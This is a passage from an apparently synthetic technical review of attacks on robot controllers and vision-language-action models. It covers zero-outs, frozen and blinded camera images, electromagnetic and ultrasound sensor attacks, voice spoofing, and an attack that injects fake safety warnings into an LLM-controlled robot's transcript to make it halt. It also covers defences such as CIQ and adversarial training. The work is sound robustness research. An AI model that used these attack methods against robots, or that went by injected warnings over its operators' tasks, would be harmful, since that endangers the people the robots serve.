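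A second problem is that the methods may not have interrupted the same number of steps. Yang and colleagues state the limit of 40 interruptions only for random timing. The white-box method and the one based on Lin and colleagues' score interfere whenever a value passes a threshold, which could happen on far more than 40 steps. If the white-box method interrupted 200 steps, some of the extra damage would come from the number of interruptions rather than their timing. Lin and colleagues avoided this problem in 2017 by plotting return against the share of steps with interference.

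It's also unclear whether the interference happened during or after training. The text describes tests on well-trained policies, but the only graph of results plots return over 600 training episodes. A policy that loses observations during training may fail for different reasons than one that loses them afterwards.

The black-box label applies to how the attack chooses when to strike, but one of the three noise types in the average uses the gradients of a trained DQN. Unless that DQN was a substitute for the network under attack, the black-box results include some white-box attacks.

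Yang and colleagues did not test a defence in this paper. They suggested training policies on noisy observations as future work, and members of the group tested a version of this a year later.

### The regret bound

Yang and colleagues also give a mathematical result for the white-box method. After $T$ steps with $d$ possible actions, they state that

$$\text{regret}_T \le \sqrt{2T\log d}.$$

Regret is the extra loss from following the changing weights instead of always taking the single action that turns out best in hindsight. Yang and colleagues call their limit on regret a constant, but it grows with the length of the run. With four actions, as in Banana Collector, the limit is about 17 after 100 steps and 167 after 10,000. It is constant only for a run length fixed in advance, which may be what they meant.

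The average regret per step shrinks from 0.17 to 0.017 in this example, which is the usual reason for wanting such a bound. But a small regret means only that the weights do nearly as well as the best fixed action. It doesn't measure how much return the robot loses or whether the program picked the most damaging moments.

The bound may not apply to the algorithm as printed. In the regret formula, actions with high Q-values have the smallest losses. The standard proof requires the update rule to increase the relative weight of these actions, but the printed rule decreases it. None of this affects the experimental results.

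### Observation attacks since 2025

Most newer studies of attacks on learned controllers limit how much an attacker can change a reading, so they leave out zero-outs. *Vulnerability Analysis for Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains that its limit "prevents arbitrary observation replacement" and restricts the attacker to changes that resemble sensor errors.

Zhang, Duan and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning in Robotics via Adaptive Gradient-Masked Adversarial Attacks*, made small changes at every step to the observations of a simulated four-legged robot. On flat ground, random noise barely reduced its average reward, from 0.975 to 0.967. Crafted changes within the same size limit reduced it to 0.623, and the robot fell in four of ten runs. The method changes the readings that matter most to the policy more than the others, but it doesn't select which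 steps to attack.

*ANNIE* (2025) describes a selectively timed attack on robots that follow spoken or written instructions. The attack alters camera frames more often early in a movement than towards the end. It too uses crafted changes rather than blank frames.

A policy with memory may be harder to disturb with isolated changes. *CIVA* (2026) reports that when a policy combines past images in an internal memory, the memory smooths out isolated noise, which makes it hard for attacks that treat each frame separately to build up an effect. Schott and colleagues cite earlier work with a similar finding. These results are about small changes, and a blank frame might affect the memory more.

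Other researchers remove readings altogether. In *Admissable* (2026), an attacker can hide up to a fixed number of the readings in an observation, and the policy trains against the most harmful choice. This is close to zeroing out selected sensors, but the attacker only chooses which readings to hide and has no budget for when to hide them. *Interaction-Breaking Adversarial Learning Framework for Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) trains teams of game-playing programs against an attacker who masks part of what each program observes. The teams became most robust when the attacker could mask a moderate number of readings, because masking too many made it hard to learn anything.

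### Black camera images at two stages of a task

Suh, Han and colleagues (2026) provide the clearest recent evidence on zero-outs in *Blackout vs. Freeze*. They tested two vision-language-action models, large neural networks that turn camera images and a written instruction into robot movements. One camera views the whole scene, and another is on the robot arm's wrist. The researchers replaced the images from one camera with black frames or with the last frame before the fault. The fault began either at the start of the task or when the gripper closed.

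The table shows how often one of the models, π0.5, completed its task in simulation. Each figure covers 150 runs.

| Fault | From the start | After the gripper closed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 95.3% | 95.3% |
| Scene camera black | 23.3% | 66.0% |
| Scene camera frozen | 2.7% | 6.7% |
| Wrist camera black | 21.3% | 77.3% |
| Wrist camera frozen | 0.0% | 69.3% |

The early faults did much more harm, except when the scene camera froze, which nearly always made the task fail. By the time the gripper closes, the arm has usually finished the part of the task that needs the most precise vision. But every fault lasted until the end of the run, so the early ones were also longer, and the experiment doesn't show how much harm a one-second blackout would do at either point.

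Frozen images were generally worse than black ones over a whole run, but a brief blackout is probably more disruptive than an equally brief freeze. For the first second after the wrist camera froze, the arm moved in almost the same direction as in undisturbed runs. A few seconds later, its movements had almost nothing in common with those runs. Black images could change the arm's direction immediately.

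The effect of a short pulse also depends on how often the policy uses new camera images. The arm takes 20 steps a second, but π0.5 plans from new images only once every five steps. A single blank frame could affect the next five actions if it arrives when π0.5 plans, but would otherwise have no effect. A test that blanked one random frame would miss the planning step four times out of five.

Besides the images, π0.5 received readings of the gripper's position and orientation and how far its fingers were open. When the wrist camera went black after the gripper closed, π0.5 dropped the object in 4% of runs, while a version trained without these readings dropped it in 29%.

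When π0.5 controlled a real arm putting a block in a bowl, it succeeded in all ten normal trials and in nine out of ten with the scene camera black, though two of those nine involved contact with something other than the block. It failed every trial with the wrist camera black or frozen. There were few trials, and the real arm performed far better with a black scene camera than the simulated one did.

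Suh and colleagues also tested a simple defence, training π0.5 with a black image in 20% of its examples. Success when the scene camera's image was black rose from about 22% to 95%. But training with black wrist-camera images raised unintended contact from 6% to 10% of steps in one test with frozen images.

### Learned timing against simple timing

*Inverting Self-Triggered Control* (Haroon, Rodríguez-Seda and colleagues, 2026) measures how long an attacker has to block a controller to cause a crash, a measurement missing from Yang and colleagues' comparison. The attacker blocks commands on their way to the motors, which hold the last command they received. The attack doesn't zero out observations, so the results apply only to the timing of attacks.

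Attacking programs were trained against four controllers on each of three simulated machines: a pendulum, a cart that balances a pole, and a drone that moves in two dimensions. They crashed every machine in every run. Simpler attackers were less reliable. One that blocked commands at regular intervals crashed the pendulum under its standard controller in only 3% of runs.

Good timing sometimes greatly reduced the amount of blocking needed. Against the drone's standard controller, the trained attacker needed about 0.8 seconds of blocked time, while the simpler attackers each needed about two. But two of the drone's other controllers crashed sooner under regular blocking, after about 0.6 seconds instead of 1.1 or 1.2. Haroon and colleagues explain that the regular bursts happened to line up with the moments when those controllers sent updates.

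The trained attacker had little timing to learn against the standard controllers for the pendulum and the cart, so it started blocking at the first step and didn't stop. A pendulum starts to fall as soon as its controller stops correcting it, whereas a Pong player can ignore the ball for most of the game. Timing therefore seems to matter most for machines that are in no danger much of the time, which would include the delivery robot in its empty corridor.

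### Using the methods as stress tests

The white-box methods assume that an attacker has the robot's internal parameters, which is rare. The robot's designers have these parameters and can use the same methods in simulation to find where a policy depends on a single reading. A useful test would try zeroed readings separately from other noise and give every timing method the same number of interruptions.

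Return alone is a poor measure of an attack's effect, because it can rise even as the robot breaks more safety rules. Fan, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Demonstration-Guided Observation Attacks on Black-Box Safe Reinforcement Learning Controllers for Robotic Systems*, tested a simulated drone required to stay inside a corridor and below a speed limit. As they increased the size of the false changes to its observations, its average return rose from 829 to 964, while the number of steps on which it broke a safety rule rose from about 9 to 256, out of 300.

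They also tested a small wheeled robot on an indoor track, altering the observations inside its software at every step and using no zero-outs. The robot left the track in 17 of 19 drives with crafted changes and in none of five with random changes of the same maximum size. Passing a test with small random noise is therefore weak evidence that a robot is safe from crafted changes or blank images.

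Designers can also calculate a minimum before running any simulation. Haroon and colleagues use a Lyapunov function, $V$, to measure the machine's distance from its balanced position. If each blocked step multiplies $V$ by at most $G^2$, then a crash requires at least

$$N \ge \frac{\log(V_{\text{crit}}/V_0)}{2\log G}$$

blocked steps, where $V_0$ is the value at the start and $V_{\text{crit}}$ is the value at which the machine crashes. For the pendulum, $G$ is 1.22 and $\log(V_{\text{crit}}/V_0)$ is 3.29 from an average starting position, so fewer than nine blocked steps can't cause a crash, whatever their timing. Nine steps last just under half a second. In the simulation, it took 30 blocked steps in a row to crash the pendulum in at least 95% of runs.

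The formula relies on a linear approximation of the machine near its balanced position and on a controller that reliably brings the machine closer to balance whenever its commands get through. It also covers only missing commands, during which the motors hold the last command received. A zero-out could cause a crash in fewer steps because a controller that accepts a false zero can send a harmful new command.

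## Recorded sensor attacks tested on robot arms

Most simulations of attacked robots replace sensor readings with zeros or calculated errors. In *Phantom Menace*, Lu, Chen and colleagues (2025) instead recorded or modelled the physical effects of light, sound and electromagnetic interference on cameras and microphones. They replayed these effects in a simulator, then attacked a physical robot arm. The arm ran vision-language-action models (VLAs), the kind of neural network that Suh and colleagues tested with black and frozen camera images.

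### From image to movement

Older robot software uses separate programs to find the objects in the image, plan a path, and control the motors. A VLA does all of this in a single neural network. Encoders convert the camera images and the instruction (say, "put the bowl on the plate") into numbers, a language model combines them, and an action decoder produces a movement. The output is typically seven numbers: how far to move the gripper in three directions, how far to rotate it about three axes, and whether to open or close it.

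An engineer can program an arm to wait when its object detector finds nothing, as happens with a blank image. A VLA outputs seven numbers whatever the image contains, so any corruption of the image can pass directly into motion, as Pan, Guo and colleagues (2026) point out in *Breaking Flow-Matching Embodied Policies with Trajectory-Coupled Adversarial Perturbations*. There is no list of detected objects to check first. The error can then grow, because each wrong movement changes what the camera sees next (*Security of Foundation-Model-Powered Embodied Agents*, 2026). The view from a wrist camera changes immediately because the camera moves with the arm.

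Some of these robots also take spoken instructions, which speech-recognition software converts to text. An attacker who jams the microphone can stop the robot from receiving instructions, even when it still has a clear view of the table.

### Eight attacks in a simulator

Lu and colleagues assume an attacker who can send signals at the sensors but can't edit the images in software and knows nothing about the model's parameters. They chose eight attacks from earlier security research:

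- **Laser blinding:** a bright pattern covers the camera image.
- **Light projection:** a projected picture appears in the scene.
- **Laser colour stripes:** a coloured band crosses the image.
- **Electromagnetic colour stripes:** interference on the camera's data link gives bands of the image the wrong colours.
- **Electromagnetic truncation:** rows of the image go missing and other rows take their place.
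- **Ultrasound blur:** the camera's stabiliser corrects for motion that never happened.
- **Voice denial-of-service:** inaudible noise drowns out the spoken instruction.
- **Voice spoofing:** a false instruction follows the real one.

For blinding and projection, the team aimed a laser or projector and recorded the resulting pattern. They also recorded a microphone's response to injected sound. They recreated the stripes, truncation and blur in software, largely from earlier researchers' descriptions.

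They replayed the attacks in LIBERO, a simulator in which a robot arm moves objects. It has four suites of ten tasks each. "Spatial" varies where identical objects are, "Object" varies the objects, "Goal" keeps the scene the same but changes the task, and "Long" has tasks that require several steps. They tested four models: OpenVLA, its successor OpenVLA-OFT, π0 and π0-fast. Each camera attack had a weak, a medium and a strong version.

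The table gives the share of tasks completed, averaged over the four suites, with the camera attacks at full strength.

| Attack | OpenVLA | OpenVLA-OFT | π0 | π0-fast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 77% | 97% | 94% | 86% |
| Laser blinding | 0% | 48% | 53% | 61% |
| Light projection | 39% | 93% | 91% | 84% |
| Laser colour stripes | 6% | 83% | 76% | 78% |
| Electromagnetic colour stripes | 46% | 96% | 93% | 84% |
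| Electromagnetic truncation | 2% | 66% | 76% | 76% |
| Ultrasound blur | 0% | 45% | 61% | 68% |
| Voice denial-of-service | 0% | 62% | 18% | 38% |
| Voice spoofing | 47% | 2% | 78% | 86% |

OpenVLA did badly in almost every test, but it also does badly when conditions change without an attack. In *LIBERO-Plus* (2025), which makes ordinary changes to lighting, camera position, backgrounds and other conditions, it completed only 15.6% of tasks, compared with 69.6% for OpenVLA-OFT. Lu and colleagues attribute the greater robustness of the other three models mainly to their use of several cameras. OpenVLA-OFT also receives readings from the arm's joints, which a monitor could use to cross-check the cameras.

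A high score in normal conditions is a poor guide to how well a model performs during interruptions. OpenVLA-OFT had the best normal score, but blinding cut its success on the Object suite from 98.4% to 5.6%. Newer models score about as well or slightly better on the standard tasks, which don't include any attacks. *NF-VLA* (2026) reports 98.35% for its own model and 96.85% for π0.5.

The results also depended heavily on the task. The next table covers the three attacks that most resemble an interruption and leaves out OpenVLA, which failed nearly every time.

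| Model and attack | Spatial | Object | Goal | Long |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA-OFT, none | 97.6% | 98.4% | 97.9% | 94.5% |
| OpenVLA-OFT, blinding | 87.8% | 5.6% | 78.4% | 18.4% |
| OpenVLA-OFT, truncation | 96.4% | 54.8% | 87.4% | 26.8% |
| OpenVLA-OFT, voice denial-of-service | 61.2% | 97.6% | 10.2% | 80.8% |
| π0, none | 96.8% | 98.8% | 95.8% | 85.2% |
| π0, blinding | 57.0% | 78.0% | 52.4% | 23.8% |
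| π0, truncation | 95.2% | 94.8% | 70.0% | 44.8% |
| π0, voice denial-of-service | 27.6% | 27.2% | 4.6% | 14.4% |
| π0-fast, none | 96.4% | 96.8% | 88.6% | 60.2% |
| π0-fast, blinding | 62.0% | 85.0% | 62.0% | 36.0% |
| π0-fast, truncation | 95.0% | 93.0% | 69.0% | 48.0% |
| π0-fast, voice denial-of-service | 65.2% | 47.0% | 6.8% | 31.4% |

Losing the instruction did the most harm on the Goal suite, where the same scene can call for different tasks. Lu and colleagues explain that in the other suites, a model can work out the task from the image alone. OpenVLA-OFT's results fit this explanation well, but π0 also failed most of the Spatial and Object tasks. An independent test in *Stable Language Guidance for Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) had similar results. When the instruction was just "do something", π0 completed 29.2% of Spatial tasks, 43.4% of Object tasks and 2.2% of Goal tasks.

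*LangForce* (2026) trained a model without instructions, and it completed 90.2% of Spatial tasks and 99.6% of Object tasks, but only 9.8% of Goal tasks. The images therefore contained enough information for most Spatial and Object tasks, and π0 probably failed on them because its training always included a meaningful instruction. A blank camera image could cause the same problem.

### How these attacks differ from a zero-out

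None of the camera attacks produces an all-zero image. To simulate blinding, Lu and colleagues blend each pixel's true brightness $x$ with the brightness $\ell$ of the recorded laser pattern:

$$y = (1-\alpha)\,x + \alpha\,\ell$$

At full strength, $\alpha$ is 0.9. If a block has a brightness of 40, the table behind it has 90, and the laser pattern is 250 at both points, the blended values are 229 and 234. The difference between block and table shrinks from 50 to 5, but the model still receives a faint copy of the scene. The simulated blinding is therefore milder than a fully saturated or all-zero image, which would leave no difference.

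The simulated truncation fills the whole image with real pixels, some of them in the wrong place, so a check for blank frames would miss it. The strong version deletes the rows between 30% and 60% of the way down, moves the rows below them up, and fills the gap at the bottom with a second copy of the last rows. The top and bottom 30% of the image end up correct, while the middle 40% shows part of the scene from lower down. As a result, an object may vanish or appear twice.

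The voice test is the closest to a zero-out because, in the simulator, the team replaced the instruction with the word "None" instead of using the jamming noise they had recorded. This removes the whole instruction, whereas real noise might leave a few words intact or make the speech-recognition software produce wrong ones.

Black images also have different physical effects from other false images. When Suh and colleagues froze π0.5's wrist camera at the start of a simulated task, the arm moved other objects by more than 2 centimetres in 43% of runs and pressed on something with a sustained force above 100 newtons in 36%. With a black wrist image, the figures were 5% and 0%. A black scene-camera image made the arm's commanded movements about a quarter smaller on average. A zero-out test could therefore make a camera failure look safer than it is.

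Lu and colleagues didn't vary the timing of the attacks. They note that an attacker can switch these signals on and off to avoid notice, but they describe no on-off schedule for their simulations or physical tests. Their results therefore don't show what a short pulse would do or which part of a task is most vulnerable.

In *Learning to Act under Visual Interruptions with Vision-Language-Action Models*, Jiang, Xu and colleagues (2026) varied when the interruption started. They recorded how long a model took to complete a simulated kitchen task, then repeated the task and cut off the cameras after 30%, 45% or 60% of that time. The software received no image from those cameras, rather than a black one. The table shows how many of its pick-and-place successes the model π0.5 kept after the interruptions.

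| Cameras lost | At 30% | At 45% | At 60% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrist camera | 6% | 10% | 20% |
| Both scene cameras | 24% | 25% | 38% |
| All cameras | 0% | 1% | 9% |

Losing one wrist camera did more harm than losing both scene cameras. Losses that began later did less harm, but they were also shorter, as in the study by Suh and colleagues.

### Results on a physical arm

For the physical tests, Lu and colleagues used a Franka Panda, a common research arm, with a camera facing the table, another on the wrist, and a microphone. They trained each model on an hour of recorded demonstrations of picking up and placing a block. Then they ran ten trials for each combination of model and attack, using attack settings they had found in the simulator.

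| Attack | OpenVLA | OpenVLA-OFT | π0 | π0-fast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5 of 10 | 8 of 10 | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| Laser blinding | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Light projection | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Laser colour stripes | 0 | 0 | 3 | 0 |
| Electromagnetic colour stripes | 0 | 0 | 6 | 0 |
| Electromagnetic truncation | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Ultrasound blur | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Voice denial-of-service | 0 | 7 | 0 | 3 |
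| Voice spoofing | 3 | 0 | 9 | 9 |

Lu and colleagues describe these results as strongly aligned with the simulations. That is about right for the voice attacks but not for the camera attacks. In the simulator, OpenVLA-OFT, π0 and π0-fast still completed between 72% and 75% of tasks on average under the strong camera attacks. On the real arm, they completed 12 of 180 trials, and π0 accounted for 11 of those. Electromagnetic stripes barely affected OpenVLA-OFT in the simulator, but it failed all ten physical trials with these stripes.

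The simulator seems to have greatly understated the damage. One likely reason for the blinding result is that the simulated version leaves a faint copy of the scene in the image. The models also had only an hour of demonstrations from the real laboratory, so they may have been less robust to any change there. The paper doesn't specify which of the two cameras each attack reached, which could matter a lot because losing the wrist camera is much worse than losing the other.

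With only ten trials, a model that would succeed 26% of the time still has about a 5% chance of failing all of them. This uncertainty matters most for OpenVLA, which succeeded in only half its trials without any attack. For π0-fast, the drop from ten successes without an attack to none under each of the six camera attacks is too large to be chance.

The arms failed in four ways: the gripper opened and dropped the object, the arm hit something, it picked up the wrong object, or it moved erratically. Lu and colleagues show an example of each but don't count how often each happened, so we can't tell which attacks were dangerous and which only kept the arm from finishing its task.

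### Training on attacked images

As a defence, Lu and colleagues retrained the models with camera attacks of random type and strength in 30% of the data, a form of adversarial training. The table compares average success under medium-strength attacks before and after retraining.

| Attack | OpenVLA | OpenVLA-OFT | π0 | π0-fast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 77% → 74% | 97% → 96% | 94% → 92% | 86% → 86% |
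| Laser blinding | 53% → 70% | 95% → 97% | 92% → 92% | 84% → 85% |
| Electromagnetic truncation | 4% → 16% | 75% → 93% | 84% → 91% | 81% → 82% |
| Ultrasound blur | 0% → 44% | 68% → 97% | 89% → 93% | 79% → 84% |

The gains were large where the models had been weak. For example, OpenVLA-OFT's success rate on Object tasks with blurred images rose from 51% to 99%. Lu and colleagues say performance on normal images fell by about 3%, but their figures average to a smaller drop of about 1.4 percentage points. The drop was uneven, with π0 falling from 85.2% to 77.4% on the Long suite.

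These tests were fairly easy for the defence because the retrained models faced the same six types of attack they had trained on, at medium strength, in the simulator. The team reports no results for them under strong attacks or on the physical arm, where the original models failed most often. The training also included no voice attacks.

Adversarial training can cause problems that don't show up in success rates on normal images. Watanabe, Sato and Yoshioka (2026), in *Lights, Camera, Malfunction*, found that training VLAs to withstand hostile lighting can leave them unable to tell colours apart. Such a robot might still pick up a block reliably without being able to pick out the red one its user asked for.

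### Making a robot stop

In the voice-spoofing test, the false instruction was to ignore the real one and not move. OpenVLA-OFT, which Lu and colleagues consider the best of the four at following instructions, almost always failed its task. The two π0 models mostly continued with theirs. That makes them harder to disable, but they might also keep going if someone shouted at them to stop.

Steinberg and Gal (2026), in *Semantic Denial of Service in LLM-Controlled Robots*, measured this conflict directly. Their attack puts a short phrase that sounds like a safety warning into the robot's audio transcript, which makes the robot halt. No sensor reading is missing or false in the usual sense. The camera works, and the transcript would be accurate if someone had played the phrase aloud.

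Four general-purpose models (Gemini-3-Flash, GPT-5-Nano, InternVL3.5 and Qwen3-VL) were each tested as the controller of a simulated home robot. At each decision, the model received a generated picture of a room, the transcript, the conversation so far and a task, such as fetching a baby's bottle. It then chose a named action, such as "pick up", "stop" or "alert human", rather than controlling the arm's movements directly as a VLA does. Without any injected phrase, the models wrongly stopped less than 0.5% of the time.

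The researchers then added different safety policies to the models' standing instructions. The table gives averages over the four models for the five most effective phrases. "Disrupted" includes stopping, calling a human, and acknowledging the warning instead of doing the task.

| Policy | Stopped | Disrupted |
|---|---|---|
| No special policy | 68% | 72% |
| Act only on a registered voice | 58% | 70% |
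| Check the warning against the camera | 31% | 50% |
| Slow down and alert the operator | 24% | 53% |
| Reason through four checks first | 22% | 42% |
| Ignore all audio warnings | 12% | 41% |
| Require three warnings in quick succession | 9% | 41% |

The registered-voice policy had little effect because the model receives only text and can't recognise a voice. The last two policies prevented most stops but far fewer disruptions. When told to ignore audio, Qwen3-VL stopped in only 10% of trials, but in another 88% it used its turn for something else, mostly acknowledging the warning.

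The disruption figures need careful interpretation because Qwen3-VL often wasted turns even without an attack. Under the ignore-audio policy, its disruption rate was only 31.5 percentage points higher with the attack than without it. The measure also counts alerting a human as a disruption, even under the policy that tells the robot to do so.

When the robot was told to ignore audio warnings, all four models responded to fewer than 7% of genuine hazard warnings, and GPT-5-Nano responded to 0.6%. Steinberg and Gal don't give the matching rates for a robot with no special policy, so it is unclear how much the instruction lowered them. The rates may already have been low. Across all the policies, a warning that a small child was approaching stopped the robot in only 2% of trials.

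If the model has only the text to go on, some trade-off is unavoidable, because a false warning and a real one can contain exactly the same words, and any rule that ignores one also ignores the other. Additional evidence can help only if it is independent. Two different warnings influenced the models more than the same warning given twice, which is sensible when the warnings come from separate sensors, but in this attack both could come from the same loudspeaker.

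Steinberg and Gal suggest that designers verify who is speaking before the text reaches the model, or leave safety decisions to separate hardware. They didn't test either idea. They inserted the phrases directly into the transcript, so their experiments don't show how often a real microphone and speech-recognition program would pick up the phrases.

### The cost of stopping as a fallback

Stopping is also a natural response to a suspected sensor attack. *ActFovea* (2026), a monitor for VLAs, halts the robot safely when the camera keeps sending an old image, and it did so in time in every run of its frozen-image tests. This prevents the forceful collisions that Suh and colleagues recorded, but the robot also abandons its task every time, so an attacker who only wants to disable it still succeeds.

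Attackers can also target a robot's decision to act. *FreezeVLA* (2025) uses specially crafted images to make vision-language-action models stop responding to instructions, but tests the attack only in simulation. The attack requires the model's internal parameters, whereas causing a false alarm requires much less knowledge.

Still, stopping is usually the right choice when a mistake could injure someone. Let $p$ be the share of alarms that are real, $H$ the cost of ignoring a real one, and $S$ the cost of an unnecessary stop. Stopping is worthwhile if

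$$p\,H > (1-p)\,S.$$

If ignoring a real hazard is 1,000 times as bad as stopping unnecessarily, the robot should stop at every alarm as long as more than about one in 1,000 is real. An attacker could therefore cause hundreds of false alarms for every real one, and stopping for all of them would still be the right policy.

Pulsed attacks make this worse if the robot stays stopped for longer than the interruption lasts. Suppose the hospital delivery robot pauses for ten seconds whenever its range sensor fails. A half-second interruption every ten seconds would keep it still indefinitely, even though the sensor works 95% of the time. An attacker could exploit this pause in the same way that network attacks exploit TCP's slowdown rule, and could work out its length by watching the robot. A shorter pause would reduce the damage but give the robot less time to check its readings before moving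 again.

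## Training a controller with labelled interruptions

A robot that can act sensibly through a half-second gap in its readings doesn't need to stop for ten seconds, so an attacker has less to exploit. In *Causal Inference Q-Network* (2021), Yang and colleagues tried to train controllers to do this by giving them labels during training that showed which observations were false. They called the method the causal inference Q-network, or CIQ. The AI conference AAAI published the final version of the paper in June 2022.

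### How CIQ works

An ordinary DQN passes every observation, true or false, through the same network. CIQ uses four smaller networks that work together:

1. An encoder turns the observation $x'_t$ into a list of numbers, $z_t$, called a hidden representation.
2. A predictor uses $z_t$ to estimate the probability $\hat{p}_t$ that the observation was interrupted.
3. One Q-network calculates the value of each action when the observation is true.
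4. A second Q-network does the same when the observation is interrupted.

CIQ uses the interference label $i_t$ to select the Q-network that determines the action. During training, the simulator provides the correct label. After training, CIQ has no label, so it uses the predictor's output instead.

At each training step, CIQ tries to reduce the sum of two errors:

$$L = L_{\text{DQN}} + \lambda\,\big[-i_t\log\hat{p}_t - (1-i_t)\log(1-\hat{p}_t)\big]$$

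The first term is the usual DQN error, the squared difference between the Q-value of the chosen action and its training target. The second term is large when the predictor assigns high probability to the wrong label, and the constant $\lambda$ sets its weight.

Suppose the delivery robot's range reading is zeroed, so the label is 1. The robot moves forward 5 centimetres and earns a reward of 0.05. The best Q-value at the next step is 4.0 and the discount $\gamma$ is 0.99, so the target is 0.05 + 0.99 × 4.0, or 4.01. If the interrupted Q-network had estimated 3.0, the first error is about 1.02. If the predictor gave a 30% chance of interruption, the second error is $-\log 0.3$, or 1.20. With $\lambda = 1$, the total is 2.22.

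Training then adjusts the encoder, the predictor and the interrupted Q-network. It doesn't update the other Q-network, so the false zero doesn't directly change that network's weights. But the predictor and both Q-networks share the encoder, so its output has to be useful to all three.

The word "causal" comes from methods for estimating the effect of a medical treatment. A researcher might fit one model to patients who took a drug and another to those who didn't, with both models using the same description of the patient. Yang and colleagues treat an interruption as the drug. In practice, CIQ uses the causal idea mainly in the label and the pair of Q-networks.

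### Black-outs in four simulated tasks

Yang and colleagues tested CIQ on Lunar Lander, Banana Collector and two versions of CartPole, one of which uses camera images. They interrupted between 0 and 50% of the observations with black-outs, frozen frames, Gaussian noise or adversarial noise.

The most useful baselines are three versions of DQN:

- A plain DQN trains on the same interrupted observations but receives no labels.
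- A DQN with a classifier learns from the labels to detect interruptions, and the Q-network can use the classifier's prediction.
- A DQN with "safe actions" also has a classifier, but when it detects an interruption, it repeats the action it chose for the last uninterrupted observation.

With 20% of observations blacked out, CIQ outperformed all the baselines, and the plain DQN performed poorly. The classifier and the held action each did well in some tasks and poorly in others. Two other baselines, which used a general method for learning from incomplete observations, missed the target score in most experiments. Yang and colleagues suggest that this method is inefficient when the interruptions have a simple, known structure.

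Both CIQ and the classifier identified black-outs with 100% accuracy, though a single line of code that checks for exact zeros could do the same. Since the two detect black-outs equally well, CIQ's advantage over the classifier baseline during black-outs must come from how it handles an interrupted observation after detecting it.

CIQ receives several recent frames together, so when the newest is blank, the second Q-network can learn to estimate the current situation from the older ones. A plain DQN could learn this too, but it would have to use the same network for true observations.

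The baselines may not all be the same size as CIQ. The text gives 9.7 million parameters for every network, while the tables list 6.9 million for the plain DQN. The difference probably matters little in ordinary CartPole, which has four numbers per frame and only two actions, because either network is far larger than the task requires.

### Bursts of noise and held actions

The clearest comparison of the methods comes from a test that used Gaussian noise rather than black-outs. Yang and colleagues interrupted 10% of CartPole observations in bursts that averaged about 2.2 steps. A controller earns one point for each step the pole stays up, and the target is an average of 195 points.

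| Controller | Average score |
|---|---|
| CIQ | 195.0 |
| DQN with a classifier | 181.4 |
| DQN that holds its last safe action | 131.4 |
| Plain DQN | 112.3 |

Training stopped when a controller reached the target, which capped CIQ's score at 195.0. The table therefore shows that CIQ solved the task but not how much better it could have become.

CIQ scored 82.7 points more than the plain DQN, and the classifier alone gained 69.1 points. Most of the improvement therefore did not require CIQ's special structure, at least in this test. An engineer who already has a trained DQN and some labelled data might reasonably try a classifier first.

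Holding the last action did much worse than using the classifier's prediction, though both methods had to detect the same interruptions. CartPole is a hard case for holding because its only actions are "push left" and "push right". Keeping the pole upright takes frequent switches between them, and repeating either one soon tips it over. At this rate, a 200-step run contains about nine bursts, and on average nearly one of them lasts five steps or more.

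"Safe" in this baseline means only that the controller chose the action from a true observation. If the delivery robot was driving straight when its camera went blank, the "safe" action is to keep driving straight, even towards a staircase. Holding the last action would work much better in a task where the right action changes slowly, which agrees with Schenato's finding that neither holding nor applying zero is always best.

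*CALF* (2026), a framework for training controllers that communicate over a network, lists holding the last command among the standard responses to lost messages. It also states that simple methods such as repeating actions and stacking frames work for small, fixed delays but fail when delays vary or messages disappear. Pulsed interruptions are irregular in the same way.

The scores also represent only a few seconds of balancing. CartPole normally simulates 50 steps a second, so a controller that reaches the target has balanced the pole for 3.9 seconds. The plain DQN managed about 2.2 seconds. A real balancing robot would have to stay upright thousands of times longer.

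### The value of a label

Yang and colleagues use their example of a reading that is always 0 or 1 to show how labels can speed up learning. In 100 steps, the controller receives on average 50 true zeros, 10 false zeros and 40 ones.

Suppose the controller needs 100 examples of what happens when the true reading is 1. Without labels, it can use only the steps on which it receives a 1, which are 40% of the total, so it needs 250 steps. With labels, it can also use the false zeros, because in this example a zero labelled as false must have been a 1. Half of all steps are then useful, so it needs 200 steps, 20% fewer.

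Labels also remove an error that more data can't correct. If the reward is 0 when the true reading is 0 and 1 when it is 1, a controller without labels estimates the average reward for a zero reading as 10/60, or about 0.17, however many more samples it collects. With labels, it learns the correct value for each state.

Each label in the example reveals the true reading as well as the interruption. But a real distance sensor has many possible values, so labelling a zero as false doesn't reveal the true distance. Labels are also unavailable after training, so a predictor then needs earlier observations or another sensor to tell a false zero from a true one.

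Labels had a large effect in the simulated tasks. A version of CIQ that Yang and colleagues trained without them scored 135.1 on CartPole, where the target was 195.

In a simulator, the program that overwrites an observation can add these labels automatically. On a physical robot, engineers could record when they switch an interfering signal on and off, but those times wouldn't match the bad readings exactly. If a camera took a moment to recover after the light went off, as in the test by Petit and colleagues, engineers using the recorded times would label the last few damaged images as true, and training would teach the controller to trust them. To label these cases correctly, the engineers would have to compare the readings with those from an undisturbed sensor.

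### Interruptions missing from the training data

CIQ learns what the interruptions in its training data look like. When Yang and colleagues trained it on Gaussian noise and tested it on adversarial noise, its average score was 165.2, or 15% below the target of 195. A variant designed for several types of interruption scored 154.2, or 21% below. Both kinds of noise are added to the observation, and neither blanks it.

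CIQ can fail on an unfamiliar interruption in two ways. The predictor may not detect it, so the Q-network for true observations acts on false data. Or the predictor may detect it, but the Q-network for interrupted observations may respond badly because it was trained on a different kind of error. The two failures need different remedies, and an average score doesn't distinguish them.

A predictor trained only on black-outs can reach 100% accuracy just by checking for zeros. Such a predictor would label a frozen frame as true because the frame contains ordinary values. It would also accept readings from a jammed ultrasonic sensor that reports its maximum distance, and from the motion sensor in Erba and colleagues' tests that reported about 14 times gravity. High accuracy on black-outs is therefore no reason to expect good results with these other outputs.

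The natural remedy is to train the controller on every output the robot's sensors are known to produce under interference. This takes laboratory work because the outputs vary even between sensors of the same type. An attacker may still find an output the engineers missed.

The rate of interruption seems to matter less than the type. Yang and colleagues also trained CIQ at one rate and tested it at another, and found that this had little effect on its performance. That is encouraging, because an engineer can list the sensors on a robot but cannot know how often someone will attack them.

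### The CLEVER-Q score

Besides measuring task scores, Yang and colleagues compared CIQ with a plain DQN using CLEVER-Q, the limit $\beta$ on how large an error can be before it might change the controller's choice. This limit was generally higher for CIQ, so its choices are more stable under small errors.

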